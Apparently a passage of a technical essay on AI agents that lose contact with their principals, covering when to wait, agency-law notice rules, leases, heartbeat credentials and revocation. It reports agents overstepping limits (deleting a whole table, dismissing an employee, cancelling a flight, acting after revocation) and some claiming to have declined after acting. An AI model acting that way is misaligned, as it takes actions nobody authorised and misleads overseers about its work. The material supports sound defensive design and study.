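A delegate that acts on what the principal would now want can deal with both the fire and the fuel. People give instructions for a reason, and a delegate that knows the reason can serve it when circumstances change. But it may guess wrongly and do something nobody asked for. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites two kinds of failure that Microsoft's AI Red Team identified. In one, an agent deletes an entire database table when a user asks it to "get rid of" a single record. In the other, a personnel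 agent dismisses an employee when a manager only wanted advice about poor performance. Neither example depends on lost contact, but an agent that cannot ask is more likely to have to guess.

### When waiting is worth the cost

The choice between acting and holding depends on three quantities. Write *p* for the probability that the principal has revised the instruction, *L* for the average loss if the delegate acts on the old version after a revision, and *W* for the cost of waiting. Acting now loses *pL* on average. Waiting costs *W*, provided that contact returns in time and the principal then gives the right instruction. The delegate should therefore wait if

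*pL* > *W*.

If instructions are revised once every ten hours on average, a 50-minute-old instruction has about an 8% chance of having changed. If the company would then have to pay $6,000 to return 300 unwanted pumps, ordering at 09:50 loses $480 on average. The agent should wait if the delay costs $200, perhaps for faster delivery, but order if it costs $900, perhaps because a team of fitters would stand idle.

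The figure of $6,000 assumes that every revision is a cut to 200. If half of the company's revisions are increases, which a second order can deal with, the average loss falls to $3,000 and *pL* to $240. How easily the company can reverse the order matters even more:

| Terms for reducing the order | Average loss from acting now | If waiting costs $200 | If waiting costs $900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company returns 300 pumps at $20 each | 8% × $6,000 = $480 | Wait | Order |
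| The supplier accepts any cut for a flat fee of $500 | 8% × $500 = $40 | Order | Order |
| The supplier takes nothing back, and each pump costs $120 | 8% × $36,000 = $2,880 | Wait | Wait |

An agent that cannot reach the company's staff may still be able to read its purchasing records. Suppose this check costs $10 and would reveal three out of four revisions. The chance of acting on an old instruction then falls from 8% to 2%, and the average loss from $480 to $120. Including the check, the total is $130, which is better than either waiting at a cost of $200 or ordering without checking. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend limiting such a check to one clear attempt, after which the agent either continues or hands the matter to someone else. Otherwise the checking can become a long delay.

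The agent can also split the order. If the plant needs at least 200 pumps whatever happens, the agent can buy those now and wait to buy the other 300 until it can reach its principal again. It may lose a quantity discount, but it avoids committing to a purchase that would be expensive to reverse.

Waiting is less attractive when contact may not return in time. Suppose the agent must order by 10:40, has an even chance of reaching the company before then, and waiting costs $200 either way. If contact doesn't return, the agent will act on an instruction that is 100 minutes old and has a 15% chance of having changed, so its expected loss is about $920. Since this happens half the time, the expected cost of waiting is about $660, compared with $480 for ordering at 09:50. The agent should order at once, although it would have waited under the simple rule.

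### When the delegate misjudges the odds

The agent only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the break-even point, *W*/*L*. With $6,000 at stake, that point is 3.3% when waiting costs $200 and 15% when it costs $900. If the true value of *p* is 8%, any estimate between 3.3% and 15% leads to the right decision in both cases.

An estimate outside that range can lead an agent to choose the more expensive option. An agent that puts the risk at 2% would order even when waiting costs only $200, and would lose $280 more on average than if it had waited. An agent that puts the risk at 20% would wait even when waiting costs $900, which is $420 more than the average loss from ordering.

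The error is larger when revisions come in bursts. In a busy hour with a 57% chance of a change, ordering would lose about $3,400 on average, but an agent that knew only the long-run rate of 8% would still order to avoid a $900 delay. In a quiet hour, it would wait if the delay cost $200, even though no change was coming.

The reason the principal is unreachable may also help the delegate predict whether its instructions will change. If the company's managers are in a budget meeting, they are probably more likely than usual to reduce the order.

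### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied the related choice of how often an agent stops to reconsider its plan. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles and holes, in which holes appear over time and the agent scores by reaching them before they disappear. They could vary how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long the agent took to plan.

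A *bold* agent finishes its plan before considering another, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents could do better, because they abandoned goals that had disappeared and noticed new ones. Slow planning favoured bold agents, since cautious agents planned much more often.

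This resembles the rule for waiting. A plan is more likely to be out of date when the world changes faster, and finding out takes longer when planning is slower. But the agents in Tileworld could observe their world at any time, while a delegate that has lost contact cannot see whether its principal has changed an instruction. The experiments are therefore more relevant to how often a delegate should make a quick check than to how long it should wait for a reply.

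Later experiments seem to weaken the case for caution. Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* used a richer Tileworld in which agents also had to manage fuel and could match tiles to holes for extra points. It compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agents scored modestly higher than the least committed at every rate, though the difference could have been chance at the slowest and fastest rates.

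The advantage of commitment first grew and then shrank as the world sped up. Pollack attributes this to two effects. In a faster world an agent has less time to reconsider, so commitment helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more. At the fastest rate, both kinds of agent scored poorly. A company that changed its order every few minutes would have a similar problem, because even a newly confirmed number would soon be wrong.

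The committed agents were still open to some new information. Pollack's method screens out options that conflict with the current plan, except those important enough to trigger an override that the designer has defined. A delegate could likewise keep to its plan despite small price changes but stop if it learns of a fire at the plant.

### Commander's intent

Armies have long had to give orders to people they might not be able to reach later. One approach is *mission command*, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces to the Prussian army. Commanders tell their subordinates what to achieve and how much risk to accept, and let them decide how to do it.

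The central part of such an order is the *commander's intent*, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. *The Science and Art of Command* (From the Green Notebook, 2022) quotes the US Army's definition, under which the intent helps subordinates act "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned." The article recommends keeping the intent to five or six lines. If a subordinate has orders to cross a bridge that has collapsed, the subordinate can tell from the purpose whether to look for another crossing or stay put.

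For the pump order, the company might write:

> We need the new cooling system at the main plant running by the 20th. We'd rather have delivery a day late than buy pumps we can't return. Spend no more than $65,000, and order only with the finance department's approval.

An ordering agent with this message could buy an equivalent model if the usual one was out of stock. After the fire, it would know not to order. It could also estimate *L* and *W* better, because the company has said which mistake it minds more.

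However, the agent would not learn of the cut to 200 from the message. If the company had redesigned the cooling system to use fewer pumps, the purpose would be the same and the agent would still have no reason to doubt the number it was given. Commander's intent helps a delegate respond to changes it can observe, but helps much less when the change is a decision the delegate cannot see.

The method also depends on trust and shared understanding, which armies find difficult even among people. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend admits that "many in our Army find the idea of Mission Command confusing or insincere." Hepworth and colleagues conclude that a machine can meet several principles of mission command in some contexts and roles but not in others. Giving an agent a statement of purpose is easier than establishing that it understands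 the purpose as its principal does.

### Advance control directives

A principal can instead decide beforehand what the delegate should do in particular circumstances. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes *advance control directives* for autonomous military systems that will be out of contact for a set period. The examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and software that responds to cyberattacks faster than a person could.

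Devitt bases the proposal on the advance care directive, in which patients record the medical treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Devitt's version would describe the system and the conditions in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also cover legal duties, responsibility for each function, safety procedures, damaged equipment and the records the system must keep. Before signing, commanders would work through possible situations in simulation, slowing down events too fast to follow and speeding up those that would take days.

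How the document is prepared matters as much as what it says. A patient who based a decision on misleading information has not made a valid choice, and Devitt argues that the same is true of a commander who received only some of the relevant facts. Similarly, a company that did not know about the $20 return fee would be poorly prepared to tell its agent when to order.

Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that medical advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition can change quickly, and it is very hard to discuss every combination of illness and treatment in advance. Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to functions for which planning is possible, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. The first point is more convincing, since the second doesn't help if the principal changes their mind.

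A directive can also be too rigid. The British plan for the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War set out the attack in detailed phases, which nearly led to disaster, according to a history Devitt cites. Stating the purpose and allowing some freedom of action could reduce that risk, but Devitt expects directives for machines to spell out many more options than orders for people do.

For a purchase, the directive can be short. The company might write that if the agent loses contact:

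- it must not order without the finance department's approval, or at more than $130 per pump;
- it may order all 500 if the supplier accepts free cancellation;
- otherwise, it should order 200 and leave the rest until contact returns.

In the original example, this agent would have ordered exactly the number of pumps the company now wanted. If the company had set the minimum at 300, returning the extra 100 would have cost $2,000 instead of $6,000, so the directive limits the loss even when the minimum is not the number the company later wants.

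### Should a delegate follow inferred wishes?

The argument for acting on what the principal would now want can be set out in five premises:

1. An instruction matters because it is evidence of what the principal wants.
2. The principal may want something else by the time the delegate acts.
3. A delegate that cannot reach its principal often has other evidence, such as the purpose of the task or news about the world.
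4. An estimate that uses all this evidence is more accurate than one based on the instruction alone.
5. A delegate should act on the most accurate estimate it has.

It follows that the delegate should do what it infers the principal now wants, even if this departs from the last instruction.

The second and third premises are hard to dispute. The first is incomplete, because an instruction also lets other people predict what the delegate will do, as the radio rule does for controllers. If the company has told its warehouse to expect 500 pumps, an ordering agent that changes the number on a guess may cause a different problem.

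The fourth premise depends on the delegate, because better evidence improves an estimate only if the delegate weighs it properly. In the tests by Merimi and colleagues, some weaker models abandoned sound plans after reading news that did not affect those plans. Such a model might do better with the instruction alone.

The fifth premise is the crucial one. An agent may be right that the company would want something and still have no permission to do it. The objection is that an agent allowed to act on its guesses can justify almost anything as what its principal would have wanted. The personnel agent, for example, could justify a dismissal as the obvious solution to the manager's problem. When contact is lost, nobody can correct the inference before the agent acts on it.

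One reply is to fix the limits in advance and allow inference only within them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that policy should define which actions are high-impact and tie that definition to particular tools, instead of leaving the model to guess from the wording of a request. A personnel agent could then suggest a dismissal, but the dismissal tool would not work without explicit approval. Similarly, an ordering agent could infer that the company would accept a different model of pump, but not a higher spending limit.

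This answers most of the objection, although enforcement is imperfect. In a preliminary test across 144 scenarios and seven model families, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. On scenarios where the agent had authority to act, the checks' usability score ranged from 75% to 92%, so they also interfered with some legitimate work. The usual remedy for missing approval is to ask for it, which a delegate without contact cannot do. The policy would have to name another person to ask or require the agent to hold off.

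Limits also have to account for harm from doing nothing. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help a nearby stranded ship if that would reveal its position. A rule that allowed inference only when it made the vessel do less would leave the people on the ship without help. The aviation rule allows for such cases by letting pilots use emergency authority. A company could give its agent a similar exception, as long as it specified which emergencies counted and what the agent could do in them.

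### Whether current agents know when not to act

A delegate can follow these rules only if it recognises when it lacks a good reason to act. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, such as a missing value, a failed tool or a conflict between two records. The agent should complete one task and decline or ask for clarification in the other. It scores only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

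Seventeen models attempted every task once. The table gives the percentages for three of them and the average for all.

| Model | Acts when it should | Declines or asks when it should | Gets both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 |

Opus was the only model better at holding back than at acting. A model's ability to complete tasks was a poor predictor of its restraint, and newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at declining than earlier ones. The test includes only models available by May 2026.

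The agents were best at recognising that they lacked a necessary tool, getting 67% of pairs right on average. They did worst with conflicting evidence, at 28%. In one such task, a user asks for a briefing on the approved 2024 version of a document, but the official register lists the 2025 version as the approved one. An ordering agent would face the same kind of conflict if its instructions listed 500 and the purchasing records listed 200.

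The consequences of a mistake also seemed to have little effect on how the models acted. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of those that only required a report. An agent that followed the rule for waiting would be more careful when *L* was large. But *L* is not always large when a task changes something, so the comparison does not test the rule directly.

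In some runs, the agent noticed the problem only after it had acted. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs in which they should have held back, agents took the action or delivered the report, then claimed to have declined. In another 17.8%, they withheld the action but did not explain why. Liu and colleagues count withholding the action without explanation as a failure, but it is a much smaller one for a delegate that has lost contact, as long as it reports the unfinished task when contact returns.

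None of the scenarios involves a principal who cannot be reached, and asking for clarification counts as a success. The scores therefore measure whether agents notice a reason to stop, not whether they choose well when nobody can answer. In the tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the problem had already appeared in a tool's output to the agent.

For a purchase, the company can have ordinary code, rather than the model, decide whether to wait. The harness can record when the company last confirmed the order, and the company can supply the return fee, the cost of a delay and its usual rate of revisions. The code can then compare *pL* with *W* and hold the order when waiting is cheaper.

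## When a delegate's authority ends

Code that decides whether to wait assumes that the agent still has permission to order. But an agent that has lost contact with its principal cannot learn that its permission has gone. Suppose the finance department withdraws its approval for the pumps at 09:30, and the message travels as slowly as the cut to 200 did. The purchasing agent reads it at 09:40 and the ordering agent at 09:55. At 09:50 the ordering agent orders 500 pumps, which the company can return for $10,000. Whether the agent had authority to order them depends on what ends a permission:

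| Authority ends | In the pump order | The order at 09:50 | Who bears the $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the principal revokes it | 09:30 | Unauthorised | The supplier |
| When the delegate has notice | 09:55 | Authorised | The company |
| At a set time, such as 09:45 | 09:45 | Unauthorised | The supplier, if it could see the time |

The last column assumes that nothing stops the order and that the company pays only for orders made with authority.

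### The rule of notice

Agency law uses the rule of notice. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the standard American summary, a principal can withdraw an agent's authority at any time, but the withdrawal takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. Until then the agent keeps what the law calls *actual authority*. A human buyer in the ordering agent's position would have acted properly at 09:50, and the company would bear the loss.

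This is reasonable because the company knew about the withdrawal and the buyer did not. It also protects the buyer, since agents may have to pay for what they do beyond their authority. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law*, an agent with a $100 limit spends $150 on delivery and owes the extra $50. If authority ended as soon as a company withdrew it, buyers could owe money for purchases they believed followed their instructions.

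A person can have notice of something without knowing it, either because they have reason to know it or because they have received a proper notification but not read it. A buyer who left the finance department's email unopened for an hour might have lost authority when the email arrived. Software agents often read messages only between actions. If the same standard applied to them, a withdrawal that reached the ordering agent's inbox at 09:48 and waited there for a tool call to finish would arguably have ended the agent's authority before it placed the order.

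Authority can also end without a message. Under the Restatement, it ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent. A buyer who read at 09:20 that the company's main plant had burned down would probably have lost the authority to order pumps for it.

### What the supplier may believe

A supplier usually cannot see what a company has told its buyer. The law protects the supplier through *apparent authority*, which exists when a third party reasonably believes that an agent has authority because of something the principal has said or done. For example, the company may have paid for the same buyer's orders for years. Apparent authority can outlast actual authority because it ends only when the third party's belief is no longer reasonable.

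Suppose the buyer reads the withdrawal at 09:45 and orders anyway. The buyer no longer has actual authority, but the supplier hasn't heard about the withdrawal and fills the order. The company has to honour the order, although it can claim its loss from the buyer. If the company had also told the supplier about the withdrawal, the supplier could no longer have relied on the buyer's word and would have borne the cost of shipping the pumps.

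A principal that revokes a permission therefore needs to inform both the agent and the third party it deals with. A message to the supplier at 09:31 would have helped even while the ordering agent was unaware of the revocation, because the supplier could have queried the order before shipping it.

### Whether these rules fit software

The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. On this view, the order would be the company's own act whether or not the ordering software had notice of the withdrawal, and the company would bear the loss as it would for a faulty machine. The rule of notice gives the same result when the withdrawal arrives late. The results differ if the software has read the withdrawal and orders anyway, because the company then has no agent from whom to recover its money.

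Legal scholars who apply agency law to AI mostly draw on it for questions and principles. *AI Agents and the Law* warns against equating software with a human agent, who agrees to act under the principal's control and can face financial or criminal penalties. It argues that agency law can still help determine who is liable when an AI agent exceeds its authority. It also notes that computer scientists have paid little attention to third parties, such as a supplier that needs to know whom an agent is buying for.

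In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) combines agency law with the economic theory of delegation to identify problems with AI agents, such as how much discretion an agent has and what it knows that its principal does not. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale, and therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure.

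The rule of notice illustrates both points. It exists partly to protect an innocent agent from personal liability, which is irrelevant to software, but protecting the supplier is as important as before. The rule also makes the company bear the risk of everything its delegate does during the exposure window. A human buyer might place one order in those 25 minutes, but software could place hundreds, so the company has more reason to end the permission by technical means.

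### Revocation at once

In computer security, a revocation usually takes effect the moment the principal makes it. Santos-Grueiro's experiments used this rule, counting a later write as unauthorised even if the agent had no way to learn of the change. The rule covers which requests a system should refuse, but not who pays or who is to blame. If a system checks the finance department's records when the order goes out, it refuses the order and no dispute over the $10,000 arises.

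It would work badly as a rule about who pays. The supplier would bear the loss from an order it had no reason to doubt, so it would have to confirm every order with the company first.

Even as a security rule, ending a delegate's authority at once is an ideal. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an editor's draft, accepts that a race between using a permission and revoking it is unavoidable. It asks systems to look up the current permission before acting instead of relying on an earlier answer. Most systems carry on when they cannot complete this check, but the draft recommends that they refuse by default, with exceptions such as emergency access that someone has explicitly justified.

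The draft also covers permissions that nobody has revoked. It uses the term "ghost execution" for actions taken under valid credentials after the task that justified them is over. Under the draft, systems should also check whether the person behind a delegation can still redirect or revoke it, because an incapacitated person cannot send a revocation. The draft's principle is that authority should end when the reason for it ends. A time limit doesn't achieve this, but it restricts how long an unjustified permission can last.

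### Leases

Gray and Cheriton proposed leases, permissions that expire unless renewed, in 1989 for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. For the pump order, a 15-minute lease would work as follows:

1. At 09:00 the finance department permits the purchase until 09:15.
2. Shortly before 09:15, the ordering agent asks for a renewal.
3. If the finance department still approves, it extends the permission by another 15 minutes.
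4. To withdraw its approval, the finance department stops renewing.
5. Once the lease has run out, any system that checks it refuses the order, even if the agent has heard nothing.

If the finance department changed its mind just after a renewal, the permission would last almost another 15 minutes. It would still have expired before the pump order went out, 20 minutes after the withdrawal. A one-hour lease starting at 09:00 would not have stopped the order.

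A shorter lease puts a tighter limit on the exposure window, but it needs more messages and interrupts more legitimate work when the link fails. The next table assumes that the agent renews just as its lease runs out, and that the link then fails for 12 minutes at a random moment.

| Lease | Longest that a withdrawn permission lasts | Renewals in eight hours | Chance that the failure interrupts work | Average interruption |
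|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 96 | 100% | 9.5 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 32 | 80% | 4.8 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 8 | 20% | 1.2 minutes |

Renewing early reduces the interruptions. An agent that renews a 15-minute lease every five minutes always has at least ten minutes left, so a 12-minute failure stops it for two minutes at most. But it sends as many renewals as it would with a five-minute lease, and a permission can still last 15 minutes after it is withdrawn.

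The ordering agent also needs a fast route to the finance department. If each renewal went through the purchasing agent and took 25 minutes to come back, a 15-minute lease would expire before its renewal arrived.

A lease in effect decides in advance that a delegate without contact should stop, so it suits tasks that can safely wait.

### Limiting the number of actions

A time limit is weak protection against a fast agent. If a lease is revoked with *T* seconds left, an agent that performs *v* actions per second can still perform *v* × *T* actions. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, proposes limiting the number of actions instead. A permission for 50 actions allows at most 50 after a revocation, however fast the agent works, because the agent then has to request a new permission.

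Parakhin compared this with other methods in a simulation without language models. An agent performed 100 actions per unit of simulated time, and the principal revoked its permission at the start.

| How the permission ends | Setting | Actions after the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| The principal notifies the agent at once | The message takes 5 units | 500 |
| The agent checks at intervals | Every 23 units, plus 1 for the message | 2,400 |
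| Lease | 60 units | 6,000 |
| Limited number of actions | 50 actions | 50 |

These results follow from simple multiplication, since the agent worked at a constant rate. They also depend on the settings, because a lease of half a unit would also have allowed 50 actions. In a slower simulation with a chain of payment agents, limiting the number of actions had no advantage. It allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorised actions, compared with 29.9 for a lease and 14.9 for immediate notification.

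A limit on the number of actions can also let a slow agent keep using a revoked permission for a long time. An agent that places one order a day would take 50 days to reach a limit of 50 actions, and for the pumps even one order would be too many. A permission that ends after 15 minutes or 50 actions, whichever comes first, would limit both fast and slow agents. Parakhin adds that an agent could use its remaining actions for the most harmful ones, and that revoking a permission does not erase what the agent has already read.

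### Heartbeats

With an ordinary lease, the delegate or the system checking it has to contact whoever issued the permission. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, describes a design for agents that create further agents, in which the checking system needs only a clock and a stored key:

1. A parent agent gives its child a credential tied to the parent's own key.
2. At regular intervals, for example every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message containing the current time period. This is the *heartbeat*.
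3. The child attaches a recent heartbeat to every request and signs the whole.
4. The system that receives the request checks both signatures and the heartbeat's age. It refuses the request if the heartbeat is too old.

To cut the child off, an operator stops the parent. No message has to reach the child or the checking system, because the last heartbeat simply becomes too old. Until then, the child can keep acting. Deochake calls a child in this position a "zombie agent" and proves that the period lasts at most

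*m* + *h* + *s*,

where *m* is the maximum age of a heartbeat, *h* is the interval between heartbeats and *s* is the largest difference between the clocks. With a maximum age of 30 seconds, an interval of ten and clocks within a second of each other, the limit is 41 seconds.

In the pump example, the purchasing agent is the parent. When it read the withdrawal at 09:40, it could have stopped sending heartbeats, and the ordering agent would have lost its permission before 09:41. The order at 09:50 would then have failed, provided that something was checking the heartbeats. Heartbeats would not have stopped an order placed in the ten minutes before 09:40. They show only that the parent still vouches for the child, and the purchasing agent would have kept sending them until it learned of the withdrawal.

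Deochake tested the design with five workers using GPT-4o-mini. After the experimenters shut down the workers' parent, workers with ordinary one-hour credentials made 175 more tool calls in 45 seconds, and their credentials were still valid for most of an hour. Workers with heartbeats made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The paper's claim of zero calls after revocation therefore applies only after the permitted period ends, and the 48 calls made before then could include many orders.

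The check also blocked a worker that had received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors. The model kept making calls, but all ten failed. In a hierarchy of 49 agents, the 48 below the root lost access within 16 seconds of the root's shutdown, under the 20-second limit.

The design depends on several assumptions:

- The clocks have to agree. When the checking system's clock was 30 seconds slow, a cut-off child could act for up to 70 seconds instead of 40. When it ran ahead, the system refused legitimate requests.
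- The parent's signing key has to stay secret, since a thief could use it to produce new heartbeats. Stopping the thief requires a message to every checking system, which is what the design is meant to avoid.
- Heartbeats have to get through. When 10% were lost at random, the system wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests, but a link that is down for a minute stops all the children behind it.

Deochake also suggests that a parent can cut off one child by no longer sending it heartbeats. This looks weaker than stopping the parent, because the heartbeat is the same for every child. If a sibling forwarded it, the excluded child would still pass the check as the paper describes it.

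### Two delegates who look alike

Deochake's design gives every agent one parent, but a delegate may have permission from more than one source. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an organisation permits a managing agent to export data, and the manager passes the permission to a second agent, which schedules an export. In one version, this is the second agent's only permission, while in the other, the organisation has also given it permission directly.

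| | Permission through the manager only | Permission also direct from the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the organisation revokes the manager's permission | May export | May export |
| Afterwards | May not export | May export |

Before the revocation, a list of who may do what is the same in both versions. To decide correctly after the revocation, a system needs to know who granted each permission to whom.

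Choi and colleagues prove that the number of such hidden differences grows very quickly. When ten delegates form a chain, there are 45 possible extra grants that change nobody's current access. Any combination of these grants may exist, so 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) situations look the same today but differ after some later revocation. A database can easily tell them apart by recording 45 yes-or-no facts. The problem arises when a system, or a summary that one agent writes for another, keeps only the current permissions.

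They also tested four open models on 16 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same current permissions but needed opposite answers after a revocation. With a short extract from the record of events, the models got both cases right in at most 2 of the 16 pairs. When they also received a trusted system's decision on whether the action was allowed, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. The second result mainly shows that the models accept a correct answer, but it also suggests that it is sensible for ordinary code to work out the permission and the model to follow it, particularly as some models answered wrongly even when the record contained enough information.

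The organisation also has to decide whether the second agent's permission returns automatically if the manager's is later restored, or whether someone must issue it again. Choi and colleagues analyse both rules. Issuing it again is safer for something like the pump order, because the delegate may still hold instructions from before the revocation.

### Revocation along a chain

*VERA* (2026) sets similar requirements for chains that cross organisations. A revocation should name one grant, leave the delegate active if it has another valid source of permission, and cut it off if it has none. Revocations made at the same time have to be evaluated together. If an organisation withdraws both grants to the exporting agent, the agent loses its permission. A system that evaluated each withdrawal separately and combined the results would leave the agent active, because neither withdrawal is enough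 on its own to end its permission.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, point out that a delegate that is offline during a revocation may later present a stored permission issued by an agent whose own authority has ended. Nobody can reach the delegate while it is offline, so the revocation has to apply the next time it attempts an action that a system checks.

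Sometimes an attacker takes control of an agent higher in the chain, and the agents below it still hold valid credentials because nobody has revoked anything. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes restricting only the affected branch and refusing a request when necessary information about the chain is missing or out of date, and illustrates these rules with worked examples. Like a short lease, refusing by default means that a broken connection can stop work that nobody objects to.

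### Withdrawing part of a permission

A principal often wants to withdraw only part of what it has allowed. The *Authorization Closure Graph* of Wang and colleagues stores permissions, facts and their consequences as separate entries, and links each entry to any others it depends on. Six operations update the graph. Five let the user give an instruction, approve a group of actions, revise a permission, revoke a permission, or confirm a specific action and its consequences. The sixth records a fact from a trusted source, such as a new price.

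In one example, a user books flights for two passengers and then changes the date for passenger B. The change cancels B's flight selection, which depended on the date, and leaves everything about passenger A in place. If B's new flight costs $120 and the user's limit was $100, the system asks only for a higher limit for B, because the user hasn't authorised the $120 price even though it is up to date.

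Before each action, the system makes one of three decisions. It allows the action if every necessary entry is current and authorised. It blocks any action that breaks a business rule the user cannot waive. Otherwise, it requests only the missing information or permission.

Suppose the pumps cost $120 each with a discount for ordering 500, and the company has set a limit of $130 per pump. After the order is cut to 200, the discount no longer applies and the price rises to $135. The system would request only a higher price limit from the company. If the finance department withdrew its approval instead, the system would request that approval again before allowing the order.

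Wang and colleagues tested the graph with three models on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. They report that it made the agents' actions safer than existing safeguards did, while still letting them complete their tasks well. Developers have to write down the rules and dependencies for each kind of task, and the method relies on trusted sources of facts and a trustworthy way of recording the user's consent. They prove that the agent asks for no more than each check needs, but the total number of questions over a conversation may not be the smallest possible.

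The graph also depends on how quickly news arrives, because it cancels a permission only when news of the change reaches it. If the finance department's message had reached the graph only at 09:55, the graph would have allowed the order at 09:50.

### When nothing more can happen

Work that began earlier may still take effect after every delegate has lost its permission. Suppose the ordering agent reserved 500 pumps at 09:25 and put a purchase request in the supplier's queue. At 09:30 the company cancels the task, revokes the agent's credentials and shuts the agent down. All three steps succeed, but the supplier's system then processes the request and turns the reservation into an order.

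Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use a case like this to define *root-scoped quiescence*. The root is the original source of authority, here the finance department's approval. The system is quiescent for that root when no message, credential or prepared action that relies on it can cause a new effect. They establish this in four steps:

1. A central record marks the old approval as ended, so nobody can issue further permissions under it.
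2. Each system that can produce an effect sets up a *fence*, after which it refuses anything that relies on the old approval.
3. Each system accounts for the work it still holds under that approval. It may close the work, show that the effect happened before the fence, or move the work to another valid approval.
4. A program compares the accounts and matches every message that one system sent with its arrival at another.

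The last step is necessary because two systems can each truthfully report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them.

When a delegate has several principals and one withdraws its approval, some of the delegate's work can be moved to another principal's approval. For example, suppose a warehouse agent works for two departments and one withdraws its approval. Shutting the agent down would also stop the other department's work, but leaving it alone might let it finish work for the department that withdrew. The agent can therefore continue only with work that the other department's approval covers.

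The procedure can conclude that the system is quiescent, that it is not, or that the evidence is insufficient. If a system does not reply in time, the procedure reports insufficient evidence, never success.

Zhu and Wang ran 17 tests of late effects, and all produced the expected result. Cancelling the task did not stop a late effect, nor did ending the old approval without a fence. Ending the approval and using a fence did stop it, even after a restart. A separate checking program accepted all 17 records and rejected 44 altered ones. The tests involved no outside providers, and Zhu and Wang chose the expected results themselves, so the tests are better evidence that the program follows its design than that it would work with real providers.

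The method covers only systems and connections that someone has registered, and it cannot undo effects from before the fence. It also needs the supplier's cooperation. If the supplier provides no fence, no way to query its orders and no final receipt, the company cannot find out whether it has placed an order unless the supplier's reservations expire. For example, if a reservation made at 09:25 expires after two hours and only that reservation can lead to an order, the company will know at 11:25 whether it has bought any pumps.

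## Checking authority at the moment of the effect

The ordering agent can check that the finance department still approves the purchase and then order the pumps a few seconds later. If the approval ends in those seconds, the agent buys the pumps without permission even though it checked. An agent can shorten this gap by checking closer to the time of the order, but the gap closes only if the check and the order are a single step.

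### The gap between checking and acting

Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in ten agents that operate websites. In one test, the user wants to buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it, but the price rises to $700 while the agent is deciding what to do. In another, a subscription pop-up appears where a link used to be, so the agent's click lands on the pop-up.

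All ten agents failed when a price changed or a one-time code expired. Three of them handled pop-ups and moving buttons because they selected an element of the page instead of a position on the screen. This did not help when the price changed, because the "buy" button was still the right element to select.

Jiang and colleagues then added a program to one agent that recorded changes to the page while the model was processing. Just before each action, the program checked for relevant changes and cancelled the action if it found any. All 14 test cases caused a failure without the program, but none did in ten attempts each with it. A warning in the agent's prompt had no measurable effect. The program reduced the gap from about 10 seconds to about 0.13 seconds but could not remove it, because browsers have no command to click only if the page is unchanged.

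In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) had less success with an earlier set of 66 tasks. Their three countermeasures together reduced the share of runs with such a fault only from 12% to 8%.

If revisions come at random, about once every ten hours, the chance that the company changes its mind during a 10-second gap is about 1 in 3,600, and during a 0.13-second gap it is about 1 in 277,000. The risk can be higher when the timing isn't random. An attacker may try to time a change to fall within the gap, and an agent's own first action can invalidate the approval for its second, as happened with the two ticket updates in LangChain. The gap is also much longer if the request waits in a queue after the agent's last check.

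### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorisation*, which moves the final check from the agent to the service that applies the effect. The service checks the authority and makes the change in one indivisible step, for example by locking its records. If the approval was withdrawn before the check, the service refuses the change. A withdrawal made during the step waits until the step is over, so any change the service makes has authority when it takes effect.

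The service applies the change only if it has at least one complete *justification*, which has five parts. Santos-Grueiro's example is an agent trying to set the status of ticket 42 in a support system. The last column shows the same parts for the pumps.

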